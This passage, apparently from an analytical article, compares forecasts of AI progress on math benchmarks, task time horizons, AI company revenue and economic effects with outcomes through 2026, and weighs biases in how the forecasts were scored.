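| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
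| Length of task completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most of LEAP | 4% | 5.7% |
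| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters | None | None |

Nearly all the inaccurate forecasts underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that later occurred, including the olympiad result, and experts gave them 24.6%. General caution about technology doesn't explain the underestimates, because the tournament's participants were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

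The two FrontierMath forecasts show how much a forecast depends on who makes it. The 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines that could do every task by 2030, were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd gave a lower figure than they did, even though he made his forecast later and for a date a year further off. He was still more bullish than most of the LEAP panel.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also measured progress in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that rose from 5% to 10% in six months would reach 25% after another year and a half if it kept gaining five points every six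 months, but 80% if it kept doubling.

The time-horizon forecasts suggest that the experts were still relying on an old trend in spring 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. That would take one doubling about every seven months, the pace METR measured in 2025. While the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase the experts expected by December had already happened. Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of the year and considers that on track.

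The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2028. At one doubling every seven months, it would arrive in autumn 2027. The experts' date implies that each doubling would take at least a year and a half, so they must have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. They may have believed that models would struggle with tasks unlike those they had learned from, or that investors would lose patience.

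These surprises have only slightly raised forecasters' broader expectations. LEAP asks its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How far to trust the scoring

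Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. A finding that almost everyone expected too little progress vindicates him, and he chose which forecasts to feature. But he openly reports his own failures. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". The 2022 tournament and Epoch's revenue figures also agree with his review, and he did not produce either.

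The timing of the review biases its results, whatever the reviewer's motives. When a quantity is rising, a review in October 2026 can already show that a forecast for December was too low, but it cannot yet show that one was too high. Todd's own median forecast for the leading developers' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he concedes that it may turn out too optimistic.

Todd concludes that AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. What they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. He also rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. Even that scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's figure was about $65 billion.

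### Slow extrapolation or a mistaken view

Most of these misses are weak evidence about what models learn, since a forecaster who believed in general procedures but relied on the older, slower trend would also have expected too little progress. Epoch AI's comparison supports this reading. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group's slight advantage could easily be chance.

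The 2022 tournament gives another reason not to treat forecasters' scores as evidence for or against their worldviews. Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving matters outside AI. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was also unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks.

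Mathematics is different because some forecasters based their low forecasts on the heuristics view itself. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Many of the LEAP experts with low forecasts likewise said that language models could not do such work without a new architecture. A quarter of the panel's experts gave AI a 20% chance or more of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and another quarter gave 3% or less. The result was nearly seven times as likely according to a forecaster who gave 20% as according to one who gave 3%, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now give the first about 87% of the weight.

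Not all of that counts against the heuristics view. Many of the low forecasters had pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. They thought this made the 2027 date almost impossible whatever AI could do, so a 3% forecast given for that reason doesn't show that the forecaster doubted AI's ability. The forecasters who lose credibility are those who wrote that the current kind of model could not find such a proof at all.

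Revenue and GDP provide little evidence about which view is right. Customers will pay for a model that handles common tasks well, even if it learned each one separately, so high revenue is compatible with heuristics. The small effect on GDP fits a model that fails at unfamiliar parts of a job, but it also fits a very general model that employers have only begun to adopt. Todd expected rapid technical progress while most of the economy carried on as normal, and he has been right about both so far.

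LEAP is best placed to test properly whether experts' views of what models learn affect their accuracy, because it has each panelist's reasons alongside the forecasts. It could compare experts who wrote in 2025 that models needed a new architecture with experts who gave equally low forecasts for other reasons, such as the prize rules or a shortage of electricity. If the first group has done worse on questions that depend on new kinds of task, but no worse on questions about revenue or power consumption, its view of what models learn would probably be the cause.
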